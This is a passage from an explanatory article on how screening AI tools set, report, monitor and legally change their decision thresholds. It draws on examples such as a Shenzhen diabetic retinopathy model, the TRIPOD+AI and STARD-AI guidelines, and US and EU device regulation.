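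A single threshold can raise a different legal question, disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that treats everyone alike affects one group more than another. In 2026 the US health department stopped using disparate impact to determine discrimination under Title VI, the civil rights law on race and national origin (KFF, *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). But American courts often apply strict scrutiny to explicit uses of race. It may therefore be legally safer for a hospital to use a race-blind tool that misses more cases in one group than a tool that uses race to correct the error.

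## Reporting the threshold and checking it in use

Clinics usually receive a threshold as one number in the software's settings, with no way to tell whether it was based on a judgement about missed cases, a shortage of appointments or a lucky result in a small study. Whoever chose the threshold should publish a short explanation of why they chose it and what results it gave, so that the screening programme can check whether the tool keeps performing as described.

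### What a reader needs to know

A report of a threshold should begin with the action it triggers, because a 10% risk may justify a blood test but not an operation. It should then give the threshold, the software version, and who chose the value, when and why. Readers need the ratio of harm to benefit if that was the reason for the choice, or the number of follow-up places if the reason was capacity. They also need to know whether the choice came before anyone saw the test results.

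The most useful results are the counts of cases found, cases missed, false referrals and healthy people not referred. Readers can use these four numbers to calculate sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and the referral rate, as well as confidence intervals if the researchers left them out. Results at several thresholds let a clinic with different costs or capacity choose its own threshold. If the tool predicts risks, the report should also cover calibration and net benefit. If it has tiers, the report should give the number of people and the observed risk in each one.

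Researchers can explain their choice of threshold in a few sentences. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (2026) tested Korean software that looks for three eye diseases in photographs of the retina. The researchers explain that the thresholds were set on separate data before the study, and that the target was 99% sensitivity because a missed case is generally worse than a false alarm in eye screening. They then repeated the analysis for targets of 95% and 99.5%.

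### A reporting table for one study

Tong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically interpretable machine learning model for early detection of diabetic retinopathy*, used routine health records to estimate which people with diabetes have eye damage. Their model is meant for health centres with few eye specialists or retinal cameras. They trained it on 1,177 patients from three centres in Shenzhen, China, and tested it on another 298 from the same centres.

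The table below would suit any screening tool. The last column shows what the main article contains, and figures missing from the article are calculated from its published percentages.

| What to report | The Shenzhen model | In the main article? |
|---|---|---|
| Action above the threshold | Earlier referral or closer follow-up | Partly (no specific action for each threshold) |
| Threshold | 10%, 20% and 40% predicted risk | Yes, without recommending one |
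| Who chose it, and why | Unknown | No |
| Chosen before testing? | "Prespecified" | Partly (no date) |
| People tested, and number with the condition | 298, of whom 42 had eye damage | Yes |
| Four counts at 10% | 27 cases found, 15 missed, 35 false referrals, 221 healthy people not referred | No |
| Sensitivity at 10% (95% interval) | 64.3% (49% to 77%) | Yes, without the interval |
| Specificity at 10% (95% interval) | 86.3% (82% to 90%) | Yes, without the interval |
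| Sensitivity / specificity at 20% | 45.2% / 95.3% | Yes, without intervals |
| Sensitivity / specificity at 40% | 42.9% / 96.1% | Yes, without intervals |
| Calibration | Intercept 0.206, slope 0.953 | Yes, with a plot |
| Net benefit at 10% | 0.078, or 0.045 if everyone is referred | Only as a curve |
| Referral rate at 10%, 20% and 40% | 20.8%, 10.4% and 9.4% | No |
| Cases in each tier | Below 10%: 15 of 236 (6%); 10% to 20%: 8 of 31 (26%); 20% to 40%: 1 of 3; 40% or more: 18 of 28 (64%) | No |

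The missing rows change how the model looks. Only three people had a predicted risk between 20% and 40%, so raising the threshold from 20% to 40% would spare two people a referral and miss one more case. The two policies are almost the same, although the article presents the thresholds as suited to different clinical aims.

The predicted risks may also be poorly calibrated. In the tier with predicted risks of 10% to 20%, 26% of people had eye damage, which suggests that the predictions there are too low. But the tier had only 31 people, so the true rate could be anywhere from 14% to 43%.

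The most important gap in the reporting is the reason for the thresholds. Even at 10%, the lowest of the three, the model misses more than a third of cases. Examining the 236 people below that threshold would find the 15 missed cases but involve 221 unnecessary examinations, or about 15 for each case found. An eye examination does very little harm, so many doctors would accept that ratio if they had the staff. Tong and colleagues rightly say that the best threshold depends on local capacity and tolerance for each kind of error, but a health centre needs the counts to act on that advice. It would also want to know how serious the missed cases were, which the data did not record.

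### What the guidelines ask for

Researchers who develop or test a prediction model, whether it uses regression or machine learning, should follow the checklist in the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024). Under item 15, they state whether the model gives probabilities or classifications, and explain how and why they set any thresholds. Other items cover performance measures (12e) and confidence intervals, including those for key subgroups (23a).

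Item 15 applies only to studies that develop a model, so a team that tests an existing product at a new threshold, as many screening programmes do, does not have to explain the threshold. The separate checklist for abstracts does not mention thresholds, so an abstract can comply fully and still report a sensitivity without the threshold needed to interpret it. Collins and colleagues describe their list as a minimum, and authors are free to add what is missing.

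STARD-AI (September 2025) fills part of this gap because it covers any study of an AI tool's diagnostic accuracy. Its item 15c requires researchers to report cut-offs and to separate those set in advance from exploratory ones, according to *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol that paraphrases the checklist's 40 items. The EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* shows that the 2015 checklist already included this requirement as item 12a, which also calls for the rationale. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* (2026) criticises STARD-AI for its length and lack of detailed instructions for authors.

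PROBAST+AI (2025) is a tool for assessing prediction studies. None of its 34 questions, 16 on how a model was developed and 18 on how it was evaluated, mentions a threshold. A reader could still catch a threshold tuned on the test data by using the questions about data leakage and whether the evaluation was appropriate. QUADAS-2, an older tool for assessing studies of diagnostic tests, includes a direct question about whether researchers specified the threshold in advance. That question is worth adding when assessing a screening tool.

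### How often studies comply

Surveys suggest that between half and two-thirds of studies meet item 15 of TRIPOD+AI, which covers thresholds. Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, found that 15 of 22 machine-learning studies met it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* (2025), a review of research on people with cancer, 14 of 28 studies did. A study that reports only probabilities can meet the item without justifying a threshold, because it has none to justify.

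None of the 22 COVID-19 studies met items 12e or 23a, but this probably overstates the problem. The studies predate the guideline. The reviewers also gave credit only when a study covered every part of an item, and they seem to have expected evidence about the stability of performance, which item 23a does not mention. The review's simpler counts of missing metrics are more informative. Of 71 models, some of them conventional regressions, only four lacked an AUC from external validation, while 39 lacked a sensitivity.

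Choosing the threshold in advance seems to be less common in some fields than in others. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence models for strabismus screening* (2025), reviewers judged 19 of 24 studies of tools that detect misaligned eyes to be at high risk of bias because they had no prespecified threshold. In *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), three of the four studies that used AI to triage mammograms had set their thresholds in advance.

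The rule for choosing a threshold also varies within a field. Of nine studies with usable counts in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), four used a threshold that came from the vendor or was built into the model, and three chose one to match the specificity of human readers. The other two maximised the Youden index on the same data they used for the evaluation, so their results probably overstate accuracy. The combined sensitivity of 73.3% and specificity of 92.4% therefore mix results from three different ways of choosing a threshold.

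Many studies do not publish enough for anyone else to work out what is missing. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis* (2025) tried to reconstruct the four counts from published percentages, as in the table above, but often could not. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* (2026) decided against a full assessment with the AI version of PROBAST because so many studies left out thresholds, calibration and other details that the result would have measured poor reporting more than bias.

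Researchers report how well a model ranks patients by risk more often than whether it is clinically useful. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026) examined 75 studies of sepsis in intensive care, of which 64 reported an AUC, 38 reported calibration and 37 assessed clinical utility. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* lists all three among its essentials. Only three of the studies tested a model prospectively.

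Journals could do more about this. Of the 53 studies that Partheniadis and colleagues reviewed, four appeared in journals that recommended the TRIPOD guidelines, and seven came with a completed checklist. A health service can also refuse to buy a product until the manufacturer fills in a table like the one above.

### Watching the tool after launch

Suppose the invented programme from the first section uses threshold A and screens 1,000 people a week. In an average week it refers 207 people, nine of whom have the disease, and misses one case. The programme can track four things, which differ in what they show and how soon they show it.

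| What the programme tracks | What it can reveal | Does it reveal missed cases? | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral rate and spread of scores | Changes in software, scanners or the people screened | No | About a week |
| Share of referred people who have the disease | More false referrals, or fewer cases found | Only indirectly | Six months or so for a moderate change |
| Later diagnoses among people not referred | Cases that surfaced after a clear result | Yes, but not all | Often years |
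| Confirming tests on a random sample of people not referred | Cases present at screening | Yes | Weeks for the first results, about a year for a firm estimate |

The referral rate is the easiest measure to track. If only chance affected it, it would fall between about 18% and 23% in 19 weeks out of 20. The influx of lookalike conditions in the earlier example would raise it to 36%, which staff would see in the first week. They should also plot the share of people in each score band, separately for each scanner, and the share who get no score. In Grampian, where the AI's recall rate roughly tripled after a scanner upgrade, a separate chart for each scanner would have pointed to the cause.

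A loss of sensitivity barely shows on this chart. In the same example, milder disease lowers sensitivity from 90% to 75%, but the programme would refer only one or two fewer people a week.

The number of cases found among referred people gives only weak evidence of the loss of sensitivity. It would fall from nine a week to 7.5 on average, but weekly counts often vary by three or more in either direction, so the programme would need about six months of results to have a good chance of noticing the drop. Even then, it could not tell the loss of sensitivity from a fall in prevalence to 0.83%.

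To count missed cases, the programme has to find out what happened to people it did not refer. It can link its records to a cancer registry or to hospital diagnoses, which costs little per person but is slow. The Swedish mammography trial published its interval cancer results three years after it enrolled its last participants.

Random testing would detect a fall in sensitivity faster. If the programme gave the confirming test to a random one in ten unreferred people, it would do about 79 extra tests a week, or 4,100 a year. It would expect to find five missed cases a year if sensitivity were still 90%, and 13 if it had fallen to 75%. If it investigated once it found ten in a year, it would have an 83% chance of detecting the fall within a year and a 4% chance of a false alarm. At $13 a test, the price in WHO's tuberculosis toolkit, the extra tests would cost about $54,000 a year.

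The same number of tests can find more missed cases if more of them go to people who scored just below the threshold. Suppose four in five missed cases have scores in the top fifth of the unreferred group. Testing half the people in that fifth would find four times as many missed cases as testing one in ten of the whole unreferred group, with the same number of tests. The programme should still use some tests on people with very low scores, because a new form of the disease that the software does not recognise would turn up there. If the confirming test is a biopsy or another invasive procedure, a second radiologist can read a random sample of the unreferred images instead, though this will not reveal disease that no reader can see.

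Positive predictive value is harder to interpret when a tool predicts an avoidable event. If a sepsis alert prompts a doctor to give antibiotics in time to prevent sepsis, the alert counts as false, so the tool's positive predictive value can fall because the tool is working. Missed cases are easier to interpret. The Michigan researchers checked the records of patients the first Epic alert had not flagged, so they could count the cases it missed.

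### Who may change the threshold

Before screening starts, the programme should name the people who can approve a change to the threshold. The group should include a clinician, a statistician, someone who speaks for patients and the manager of the follow-up clinic. A manager deciding alone could give too much weight to the waiting list. The contract should also require the manufacturer to tell the programme about every software update, because an update could change what a score means.

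The group also needs to agree in advance what will trigger a review. If staff investigate whenever the weekly referral rate falls outside the range expected by chance 95% of the time, a stable programme will have two or three false alarms a year. Wider limits, of about 17% and 24.5% here, would produce one roughly every seven years. A check on the monthly average is slower but can catch smaller shifts. In Manila, a rule agreed beforehand would have required more evidence than the 88 people on whom the first change was based.

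An alarm is a reason to look for its cause, and the threshold may not be the right thing to change. If one scanner has a fault, for example, changing the threshold for everyone would hide the fault and harm the people screened on the other machines.

Ordinary monitoring data also make it easier to assess raising the threshold than lowering it. Everyone above the threshold gets the confirming test, so the programme can calculate exactly how many tests a higher threshold would save and how many known cases it would miss. It cannot do the same for a lower threshold, because nobody below the current one had the test. Over several reviews, this can push the threshold steadily upwards. Testing a random sample of low scorers would provide the missing data, and may be worth paying for for this reason alone.

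Each threshold change should go into a permanent log with the date, the old and new thresholds, the software and scanner versions, the reason, the evidence, the expected effect and the names of those who approved it. A later reader cannot tell what a score of 50 meant without knowing the software version.

The programme then has to test the new threshold on people whose results were not used to choose it. It can start with stored images that have known diagnoses. It can then apply both the old and new thresholds for a few weeks, acting only on the old one, and compare who would be referred under each. This comparison shows the new workload but not the new sensitivity, so random testing needs to continue after the switch. The weekly charts should restart with new expected values.

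### What device law says about a changed threshold

In the United States, the duty falls mainly on the manufacturer. Under 21 CFR 807.81, a company whose device was cleared through the usual route, a 510(k), must file a new application before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Moving a fixed threshold changes both sensitivity and specificity, so it will often require a new application. For retinal diagnostic software, the category the FDA created for IDx-DR, 21 CFR 886.1100 also requires a protocol describing how large a technical change would have to be to significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

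A company can avoid a new application by getting approval for the change in advance. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, allows this through a "predetermined change control plan". In its guidance on such plans for AI software, updated in August 2025, the FDA recommends that a company describe the intended changes, how it will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. For example, a plan could let the company set a separate threshold for each site within a stated range if a local test of a stated size showed adequate sensitivity. This seems the best legal route for tools that need local calibration, because the FDA reviews the method once instead of reviewing every new threshold.

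In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) governs software that reads medical images. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a private organisation called a notified body checks the manufacturer's quality system and technical documents. The manufacturer must tell the notified body about planned substantial changes to the quality system or to the range of devices it covers. For some high-risk devices, the manufacturer also needs the notified body's approval for any change that could affect safety or performance. Manufacturers must also collect data on how a device performs throughout its lifetime. A separate regulation (2017/746) covers tools that analyse blood or other samples.

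The EU's AI Act adds a rule much like the American one. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after launch, changes that the company planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices.

If a product's instructions let users choose a threshold within a certain range, doing so is ordinary use. A European hospital that overrides a fixed threshold may take on the manufacturer's legal obligations, because Article 16 of the Medical Device Regulation places them on anyone who modifies a device in a way that may affect its compliance. A hospital that finds a fixed threshold unsuitable should therefore send its local results to the manufacturer and ask for an authorised change. If patients are at risk in the meantime, it can stop using the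 tool.
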